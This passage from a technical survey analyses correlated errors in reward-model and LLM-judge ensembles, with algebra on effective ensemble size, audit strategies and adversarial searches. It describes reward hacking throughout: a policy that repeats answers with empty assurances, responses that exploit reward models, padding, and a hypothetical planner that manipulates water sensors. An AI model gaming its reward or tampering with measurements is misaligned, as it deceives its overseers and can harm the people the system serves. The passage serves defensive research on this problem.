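Some errors do differ between base models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) attacked three leading reward models one at a time, searching for bad responses that the model scored highly. The model built on Gemma overrated responses that merely repeated the prompt, and one built on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 overrated responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Gemma-based model worked only weakly on the others, and attacks did not transfer at all between the two Nvidia reward models, which have different base models. An ensemble of the three should catch many of these responses. But a policy trained against all three at once would be rewarded most for the mistakes they share.

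Mixing base models also improves accuracy on ordinary tests. In *BaseReward* (2025), a more diverse ensemble that drew on two different base models for images and text raised average accuracy on text benchmarks from 80.7% to 82.7%. Those benchmarks involve no optimization against the ensemble, so they don't show whether it would resist exploitation.

Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared errors only modestly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, using labels from 100 people as the standard. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from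 each family did not raise the effective ensemble size. Family mattered more on RewardBench's preference comparisons, which are closer to a reward model's task. There, the correlation was 0.11 higher within families than across them, but only two families had more than one member, so the comparison relies on two within-family pairs.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect of shared origins among 349 open models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer or an architecture each added about 7 percentage points. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong option, or from mistakes in the answer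 key, which would mark accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer. If the rest reflects real similarity in the models' errors, mixing base models will help less as the models improve.

The higher correlations in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) are weaker evidence. The paper reports that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and it suggests overlapping training data as one possible reason. But it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction. Even forecasters with nothing in common would therefore show some correlation.

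*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides the most direct test under optimization, using language models as evaluators without training them as reward models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was trained on school mathematics problems. Its reward was the log probability that the evaluator would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. With the policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, but with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its answer and insert empty assurances that no other conclusion was possible.

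The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy learned to produce formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators scored highly, even though the answers were wrong.

Averaging logarithms is a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of 31%, whereas an ordinary average would be about 75%. One firm objection therefore lowered the reward sharply, but the policy still found arguments that earned a high reward. All four evaluators were fairly small, and most language models of that kind may tend to agree with confident text. Information from outside the ensemble largely prevented the collapse. The evaluator was shown the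 correct answer on 1% of the training problems, and this helped even when the policy was the only evaluator.

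## How shared errors limit any ensemble

Simple algebra shows the most that averaging can help when ensemble members share some of their errors, and why their scores can't be used to measure how much error they share.

### Shared and individual error

The error of member j on a response has two parts:

e_j = c + u_j,

where c is the shared error, the same for all J members, and u_j is the member's individual error. Assume that both parts average zero over the candidate responses, that the individual errors are independent of one another and of c, and that each member's total error has variance σ². If ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, then c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

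Averaging the scores leaves c untouched and divides the variance of the individual part by J. The error of the mean therefore has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With independent members it would be σ²/J. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many members the developer adds. The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers.

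The disagreement between members, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, has an expected value of

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The shared error cancels out of this. The table assumes σ = 1 and normally distributed errors. Its last column is the expected error of the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses.

| Members | Correlation | Error variance of the mean | Effective size | Expected disagreement | Winner's excess |
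|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 2.41 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 1.79 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.77 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the winner's excess from 2.51 to 1.94, and adding more members cannot bring it below 1.77. Five sixths of the 1.94, or 1.62, is error that all five members share, so a sixth member with the same shared error would still overrate the winner by 1.62.

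The error variance of the mean and the expected disagreement add up to σ². Low disagreement can therefore mean that the members are accurate or that they make similar errors. Five members with independent errors and σ² = 0.1 have an expected disagreement of 0.08, and so do five members with σ² = 1 and an error correlation of 0.9. But the error variance of the mean is 0.02 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

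In this model, when the errors are normally distributed, the members' deviations from their mean are independent of the mean's error, so the members disagree as much, on average, about an overrated winner as about any other candidate. A penalty for disagreement can help only if errors are larger on some responses than on others, as with the familiar and strange responses in the first section. It can protect against shared error only if the shared and individual errors also grow on the same responses.

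### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

To prove that no calculation on the scores can recover the shared error, Afrin and Shihab write member j's score for response y to prompt x as

r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y),

where q is the true quality and b_j is the member's arbitrary constant for the prompt. Now take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the candidate responses. Add it to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

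q′ = q + h and e′_j = e_j − h.

The two changes cancel, so every member gives every response the same score as before, even though the true quality and the shared error have both changed.

For example, suppose all members score a short answer 1, a medium one 2 and a long one 3. These scores fit at least three accounts of what people want:

| Answer | Score | Quality if length helps | Quality if length is irrelevant | Quality if length hurts |
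|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Picking the highest score gives the best answer in the first case and the worst in the third. Adding individual errors to the scores wouldn't change this, because those errors would be the same in all three cases. The proof covers every statistic a developer could compute from the scores, including the correlations between members, so adding members or unlabelled responses doesn't help either.

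Getting past this limit requires either an assumption or outside information. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that scores from several language models reflect both true quality and hidden influences, such as a bias toward long answers, that affect many of the models at once. When the scores are roughly normally distributed, the method finds the main patterns of shared variation and treats the strongest one as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8%.

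For ordinary responses, it is reasonable to assume that the strongest pattern shared across the models' scores reflects quality, but optimization could undermine this assumption. Once a policy has learned to pad its answers, they may differ more in padding than in quality, and the strongest shared pattern would then be the models' error of rewarding padding. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

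### What a search can gain from the remaining error

Even when nobody can observe the shared error, a limit on its size also limits the damage from best-of-n. Afrin and Shihab assume that the members' errors are jointly sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with some stated variance. Let v be that variance for the error of the mean. For the response with the highest mean score, they prove that:

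- the expected overstatement (score minus quality) is at most √(2v log n), plus the average of the members' constants for the prompt
- the expected regret (how much worse the response is than the best of the n candidates) is at most 2√(2v log n)

The first proof uses the fact that, for any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all n candidates. Under the assumption, each exponential averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ bounds the expected largest error by (log n)/λ + λv/2. The bound is smallest at λ = √(2 log n/v), where it equals √(2v log n).

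Regret is bounded because the winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate. The winner can therefore be worse by at most its own error minus the best candidate's error. That difference is at most the largest error minus the smallest, and the first bound applies to both.

With five members, a correlation of 0.5 and n = 100, the bounds are 2.35 for overstatement and 4.70 for regret. The overstatement bound is fairly close to the 1.94 in the table. The regret bound is loose, since regret is zero when all candidates are equally good.

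Both bounds depend only on v log n, so the effective size works like an exponent on the number of candidates. An ensemble with an effective size of 1.67 has the same bounds with about 2,150 candidates (100^1.67) as a single member has with 100. Unlimited members with a correlation of 0.5 would raise that number to 10,000.

However, a developer can't use the measured variance of the errors as v. In the earlier case, the scores are wrong on only one response in 10,000. If all members overrate that response by 10 points, the error variance is 0.01, and using it as v would put the expected overstatement at no more than 0.43 for n = 10,000. But a search of that size finds that response 63% of the time, so the expected overstatement is about 6.3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the errors are not sub-Gaussian with v = 0.01.

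The candidates don't have to be independent, and the bounds also cover a search that uses earlier scores to choose each candidate, as long as the errors, given everything seen so far, average zero and are sub-Gaussian. Reinforcement learning tends to break this condition by moving the policy toward responses that the ensemble overrates on average, and Afrin and Shihab don't claim that their bounds apply there.

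### Measuring shared error from outside

Estimating shared error requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, an exact check of a mathematical answer or a separate reward model. Any noise in this measure looks like shared error. If the measure is q + η, where η is its noise, each member's measured error is e_j − η. The noise therefore shifts every member's measured error by the same amount and leaves the disagreement between members unchanged.

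Noise in the outside judge can make ensemble members' errors look much more correlated than they are. If five members have independent errors of variance 1, and the judge's noise also has variance 1, each measured error has a variance of 2. Each pair of measured errors has a covariance of 1 because both contain the same judge noise. The measured correlation is then 0.5, which gives a measured effective size of 1.67, although the true effective size is 5.

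An outside judge that shares the members' mistakes makes the ensemble look more independent than it is. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used one language model to grade others on multiple-choice questions. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models.

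Afrin and Shihab propose computing the members' errors separately against two outside measures, then taking the covariance between the two sets of errors. Noise in the measures drops out of the covariance if it is independent between the two measures and independent of the members' errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, the estimate from a single noisy measure rose as high as 1.63, while the estimate from two measures stayed at about 0.62.

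Finding two such measures is harder in practice. The researchers compared two reward models from different families, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model must be a poor guide to quality on those prompts.

### An audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab then measured the effective size of real ensembles. They used two small policies, drew 32 responses to each prompt and picked the one with the highest mean score. The four-member ensemble combined two DeBERTa reward models with one built on Gemma and one on Mistral, and they used a separate Llama-based reward model to judge the results.

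| Policy | Members | Effective size | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million parameters | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 500 million parameters | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

The ensemble reduced score inflation by a third to almost a half, but reduced regret by only 10 to 16%. The estimated effective ensemble sizes depend on the Llama-based judge. The true sizes are larger than 1.5 if the judge's noise is independent of the members' errors, but could be smaller if the judge shares those errors.

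A second audit avoided this difficulty by using mathematics problems with known answers. It used every possible combination of five reward models to choose among 32 responses to each problem from the smaller policy. This policy rarely solved a problem, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct response among the 32. The table shows how many correct responses each rule selected with all five reward models.

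| Rule | Correct responses selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimize error variance | 13 |
| *CARE* | 11 |

Averaging five members raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average result for a single member and clearly reduced score inflation. No other rule did clearly better or worse than the plain mean, though differences this small would be hard to detect with 120 problems.

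Afrin and Shihab also tried to use their theory to calculate a certificate, or guaranteed limit, on overstatement and regret from labelled data. The calculation uses the known range of the scores instead of the sub-Gaussian assumption. With 80 pairs of responses, the median estimate of the error variance was 0.017, but the allowance for estimation error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations they tried, the certified limit was no tighter than the limit already implied by the range of the scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

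### Panels of language models

The largest measurements of shared error come from language models used as judges. Developers increasingly use these judges to supply rewards, although they are not trained reward models.

On the sentence-comparison task described earlier, the errors of Kohli's nine models had a mean correlation of 0.39. This gives the panel an effective size of 2.18, and adding more similar models could raise that to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine real models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

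More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel, apart from one unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective size to 1.94. Panels of human annotators had effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8, but this comparison favours people because the correct label was the majority vote of 100 human annotators.

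A much larger panel did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same kind of task and found that 32 models had an effective size of 1.97 to 2.23. When they compared the panel's votes with the full distribution of human labels instead of only the majority label, the panel's error matched that of 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested whether mixing strong and weak models helps. Its judges chose which response was better in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench.

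| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective size | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Frontier and open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. A frontier model and an open model had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding the five open models raised the effective size from 1.88 to 3.83.

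Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, however, and the panel with the smallest effective size was the most accurate. Effective size compares an ensemble with its own average member, so adding bad members can raise it. Three members with an error variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 1.5. Adding three independent members with an error variance of 9 each raises the effective size to 5.5, but it also raises the error variance of the mean from 0.67 to 0.92.

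Some of the correlation among the frontier models' errors may come from wrong labels. If 3% of the labels are wrong, two otherwise independent judges that each score 92% will have an error correlation of about 0.36, because both are marked wrong on the mislabelled items. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among the open models. But those models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so mislabelled items make up a smaller share of their apparent errors than of the frontier models'.

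Reward models give numerical scores, and errors in numerical estimates can be even more correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. On three of its four datasets, the errors of different models were correlated at 0.56 to 0.60, which caps the effective size below 2. On the fourth, the correlation was 0.37. Repeated answers from a single model were correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, so asking the same model again added very little.

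### When all members fail together

Correlations between pairs of members don't determine how often all members fail at once. If three judges are each wrong half the time and the correlation between any two is zero, all three could be wrong together 25% of the time or never. It is 25% if the number of wrong judges is always odd, with each possible combination equally likely. It is never if the number is always even, again with each possible combination equally likely.

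*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this gap with 67 models on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while estimates based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 to 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models can also fail on the same problem by giving different wrong answers, whereas a reward ensemble is vulnerable when all its members overrate the same response.

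*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 items on which one scoring model was confident and wrong. The median of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of them. If the models' errors had been independent, the median should have corrected many of them, although some of the labels used to judge the answers may be mistaken.

Measured correlation can fall as a panel becomes less reliable. Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 20% of the pairs in another dataset. They chose pairs where the judges most influenced by the order of the responses already supported the response that the reversal labelled worse. At 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the panel's effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, the majority was right only 79% of the time, compared with 90% when 5% of the labels were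 reversed.

### Why voting accuracy is a weak test

Most of these studies measure how often a panel is right on a fixed set of items. That accuracy depends on how common errors are, but the result of optimization also depends on how large the errors are and whether a policy can find them. An ensemble that overrates one response in 10,000 would score almost perfectly on voting accuracy.

Accuracy on fixed items can also mislead because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, training applies the reward model only to the policy's own outputs. Even without this problem, an overall measure of agreement can hide poor selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. When used to pick the best of four responses, the judge captured only 21% of the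 possible improvement over a random choice. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

Training can also turn a few shared mistakes into a general rule. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with language models as judges. The judges had to be strict to teach the models to abstain, and they were especially likely to reject answers about former countries. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of such countries. After training, a Llama model abstained on 98% of the questions about former countries' capitals that it could answer before, although none of those questions had appeared in training.

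A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers, and the trained models then refused to answer questions about at least 85% of the former capitals they had known. The models' overall accuracy and abstention rate didn't reveal the problem.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed by hand only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Refusals rose from 5% when all 12 were accepted to 90% when all 12 were rejected. The training set had 750 questions, so these 12 verdicts could change a judge's measured accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points.

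Isolated mistakes did much less damage. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually memorized it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. Errors that follow a pattern are therefore the most dangerous in training, and they are also the errors that judges are most likely to share.

Disagreement between judges can still help with errors they don't share. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, with Gemini and DeepSeek models scoring its responses. Training on the average of the two scores gave 0.307 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.296 for Gemini's scores alone and 0.338 for DeepSeek's alone. Excluding the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. This is only slightly better than DeepSeek alone, and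 some of the difference may come from choosing the best of several disagreement thresholds.

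## Using disagreement to find and repair errors

Leaving out the responses on which judges disagree protects training but doesn't correct the judges' errors. Developers can instead have people label those responses, then retrain the reward model on the new labels. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, which means using the model's own uncertainty to choose which examples people label. Choosing selectively saves labeling time, which can be substantial. Gleave and Irving calculate that at five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons of summaries take over four years of full-time work.

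### Label selection against random choice

Using ensemble disagreement for this purpose had already made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the Atari and robot tasks tested by Christiano and colleagues. Gleave and Irving tried the same approach with language models, using copies of one 417-million-parameter pretrained model. Each copy had a new final layer and was trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

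They started with 92,858 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and hid the labels. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, until it had 4,096 labels. The researchers compared four ways to pick the one:

- at random
- the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50%
- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most
- the comparison that a randomly chosen member scored highest (Thompson sampling)

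Over five training runs, no method did significantly better than random choice.

Labeling the examples whose predictions are near 50% can be inefficient, because such a prediction can reflect label noise, and then one more label adds almost no information. Choosing examples by ensemble disagreement should avoid this problem, since members that have all learned that people are evenly split will agree on 50%.

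To find out why disagreement didn't help, Gleave and Irving measured how well it tracked error. They trained an "oracle" model on all the human labels, then trained ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement only weakly indicated which predictions were wrong.

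However, even a good uncertainty estimate can have a correlation as low as 0.36. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half of the comparisons and 2 on the other half, and the uncertainty estimate identifies the two halves perfectly. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error would still be only about 0.35, because many errors in the uncertain half would be small. The active learning result is also ambiguous. Even with all the labels, a reward model of this size agreed with the annotators on only 62% of test comparisons, so there was little room for one method to outperform another.

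Gleave and Irving suspect that shared pretraining weakened the correlation. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps each member close to the pretrained model, which also keeps the members similar to one another. The later T5 experiments support this explanation. Gleave and Irving also suggest that ensembles with thousands of members might be good enough, since the correlation rose with ensemble size. But larger ensembles also estimate the variance more precisely, which probably explains part of the rise. The estimate's relative standard error is 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42.

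### Later tests of label selection

Most later tests have also found random selection hard to beat. Afrin and Shihab trained a small policy with DPO, either on prompts where reward models disagreed or on random prompts. Selecting by disagreement scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points in three runs, too few to rule out chance. The labels also came from the ensemble's mean score, so they couldn't have corrected any error in that mean.

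Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, used the policy's own uncertainty instead of an ensemble. Their method picked the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the response pairs with the largest implied difference in reward. It had no consistent advantage in win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some collapses in benchmark accuracy. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy and two of the judges, random selection lowered average accuracy by about 10 and 12 points, with large differences between runs, while their method hardly changed it.

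A pair of responses can also be a poor choice for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), some methods found good responses but did worse than random sampling because the two responses in each pair were too similar in quality. Looking for pairs with large differences in quality worked better. Active selection also gave no advantage over random selection for any of the methods in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) when human labels replaced synthetic ones.

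*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports the clearest success, using reward models that score each step of a solution. Training on 256,000 examples actively selected from a pool of over a million gave consistently better results than training on 256,000 chosen at random from the same pool. This may be because people disagree less about whether a step is correct than about which summary is better, so uncertainty about a step more often means the model has something to learn.

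### Searching for responses that split the models

These methods mostly choose among responses that already exist or that a policy normally produces. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* instead trains a policy to produce responses that one reward model scores highly and a second scores poorly, then uses those responses as training examples.

A preliminary test suggests why a search might succeed where ordinary selection fails. For a policy's normal responses, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward (−0.05). For responses found by the search, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. Extreme disagreement was therefore a useful sign of low gold reward, but small differences in disagreement were mostly noise, which is also a reason not to penalize every small disagreement during training.

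The researchers attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the new response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the judges were people, who rated about 50 pairs per model, and when they were two language models.

| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
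| Skywork, built on Gemma, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Optimizing a policy for too long produced successful attacks only 18 to 24% of the time, according to the human judges. The 24% from Llama 405B in the middle row stands out. That judge and the reward model are both Llama models, so the same responses may have fooled both.

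The weak transfer of these attacks between reward models supports checking one model's scores against another's, but the search design caused some of it. For the Skywork and 340B models, the second reward model was Llama-Nemotron, so the search looked for responses that Llama-Nemotron scored poorly. The attacks on Llama-Nemotron are better evidence because they used a different second model and still didn't fool the 340B model.

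The researchers tested the repair on smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward models. They added about 1,000 pairs to the preference data, each with an ordinary response marked as better and an adversarial one marked as worse. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained with the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. Judged by a gold reward model, they also did at least as well as policies trained on an ensemble's mean reward or on that mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The best reward reached during training rose only slightly, and the whole process took three times as much computation. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar to one another.

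No person labelled these pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if the second reward model gives it a very low score, which was usually true in the attacks on the large models. But if the second model is wrong, the repair trains the first model to make the same mistake.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, propose using their search to find comparisons for people to label. One policy writes a response, and another writes an alternative that makes the members of an ensemble disagree as much as possible about which is better. The first policy learns to write responses for which such alternatives are hard to find. In small experiments, the trained policies produced more comparisons on which the members disagreed strongly and their average preference contradicted a synthetic oracle's.

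Both searches miss errors that all the models share, as their developers acknowledge. The searching policy is rewarded for finding responses on which the models disagree, so training steers it away from a response that every model overrates by the same amount.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can also use uncertainty while the policy is training, by sending uncertain comparisons to a better but slower judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that reads two responses together and predicts which is better. They compute its uncertainty with a version of the last-layer formula. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides instead. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which style often favours the wrong response.

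| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 44% of pairs achieved 69% of the improvement from sending it every pair. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on these pairs than on random ones, but selecting pairs by uncertainty was still more accurate than selecting them at random for the same amount of time.

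The benefit for trained policies is less certain. With about 18% of comparisons sent to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions, was 29.8% with pairs selected by uncertainty and 28.5% with pairs selected at random. Without the stronger judge, it was 28.1%. But when a random 6% of comparisons were sent, the win rate was 26.5%, lower than when none were, so differences of this size may be mostly variation between runs.

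How well routing works also depends on the measure of uncertainty. Landesberg found that the gap between a judge's scores was nearly useless, because it mixes uncertainty with the difficulty of the prompt. Asking the judge for a 95% range around each score and routing by the width of that range captured 26% of the best achievable gain, compared with 5% for the score gap. Scoring each response several times and measuring the spread worked about as well.

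Xu and colleagues suggest having people judge the most uncertain cases, which would also provide new training data from the policy's own responses. But no form of routing based on uncertainty corrects a reward model that is confident and wrong.

### Dividing a label budget

Suppose a policy produces 10,000 responses and the developer can pay for 1,000 human labels. The ensemble overrates 500 responses, 300 because of individual members' errors and 200 because of a shared error, such as rewarding padding. Disagreement flags 1,000 responses, including 270 of the first group and none of the second. The table shows what the developer can expect to find by splitting the labels between flagged responses and a random sample of the other 9,000.

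| Labels on flagged responses | Random labels on the rest | Individual errors found | Shared errors found | Chance of finding any shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 270 | 0 | 0% |
| 900 | 100 | 243 | 2 | 89% |
| 700 | 300 | 190 | 7 | 99.9% |

Labeling a flagged response reveals an error 27% of the time, about ten times as often as labeling a random response from the rest. Labeling only flagged responses would therefore find more errors, but it would give the developer no hint of the pattern behind the 200 padded answers. Random labels can turn up a few of those answers, which can be enough to reveal the pattern. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) calls such confident errors "unknown unknowns" and says that active learning cannot discover them.

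Random labels also let the developer estimate how many errors remain. If 300 of them reveal 8 errors, the estimate for the 9,000 unflagged responses is 240 errors, with a standard error of about 84. If they reveal none, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 90 errors.

This estimate stays valid even if the ensemble is badly wrong. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more elaborate method that combines simulated judges with random human checks. Raising the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82 did not invalidate the results. The judges' quality affected only how many human labels the method needed.

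*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this mixture of targeted and random checks into a rule with a guarantee. A person checks every case whose confidence is below a threshold and a random fraction γ of the others. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ, where α is the share of errors that the developer is willing to miss and η is a step size. When a check below the threshold finds an error, the threshold falls by ηα. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each rise is 0.17 and each fall is 0.001.

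After n errors, the expected share missed differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n. In the example, this bound is one percentage point after 12,000 errors. The bound holds for any confidence scores, but people must check more cases when the scores are poor. If confidence is unrelated to error, they must check about 90% of all cases to catch 90% of the errors.

The choice of which responses to label also matters. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated one response in 10,000, and best-of-n with n = 10,000 returned such a response 63% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the developer would need to label about 30,000 random responses from the reference policy, but only three of those that best-of-n selected. Because optimization makes rare errors more common, random audits are most useful on the optimized policy's outputs, and developers need to repeat them as the policy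 changes.

Random audits can still miss errors that the auditors share with the reward model. If annotators under time pressure prefer padded answers, they will approve the padding that their earlier labels taught the model to reward. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor always recognizes an error. This assumption is reasonable when the auditor can check a mathematical answer exactly, but much less so when the auditor must judge which of two summaries is better.

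## Whether a penalty can protect a value model from a much stronger optimizer

Audits require people to recognize an error when they see it, and penalties require the uncertainty estimate to rise where the errors are. Both conditions are harder to meet when the policy is much more capable than the model that scores it. Researchers disagree about whether a penalty could still protect the score in that case, and they argue mostly from theory and analogy because the optimizers in experiments are still fairly weak.

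### How a search gets past the penalty

The uncertainty estimate has errors, as the score does, so a stronger search is more likely to find an input where the score is much too high and the estimated uncertainty is much too low.

Suppose a city's water company uses an AI planner. The planner's value model is an ensemble trained on past plans and the water pressure that sensors recorded afterwards. The planner carries out the plan with the highest penalized score, using λ = 2. Doing nothing is worth 0.

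| Plan | True value | Score | Uncertainty | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the leakiest pipes | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Install a new type of valve | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Double the pump pressure | −5 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Make the sensors read high | −20 | 15 | 0.5 | 14 |

If the planner never considers manipulating the sensors, the penalty works, and the planner repairs the pipes instead of doubling the pressure and bursting them. If it does consider manipulating the sensors, that plan scores highest even with the penalty, although the company's customers run out of water. The ensemble members all correctly predict high sensor readings, so they don't disagree and the penalty stays small.

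Now suppose one in a million of the planner's proposals is the sensor plan, and the other three are common.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding the sensor plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −10.8 |
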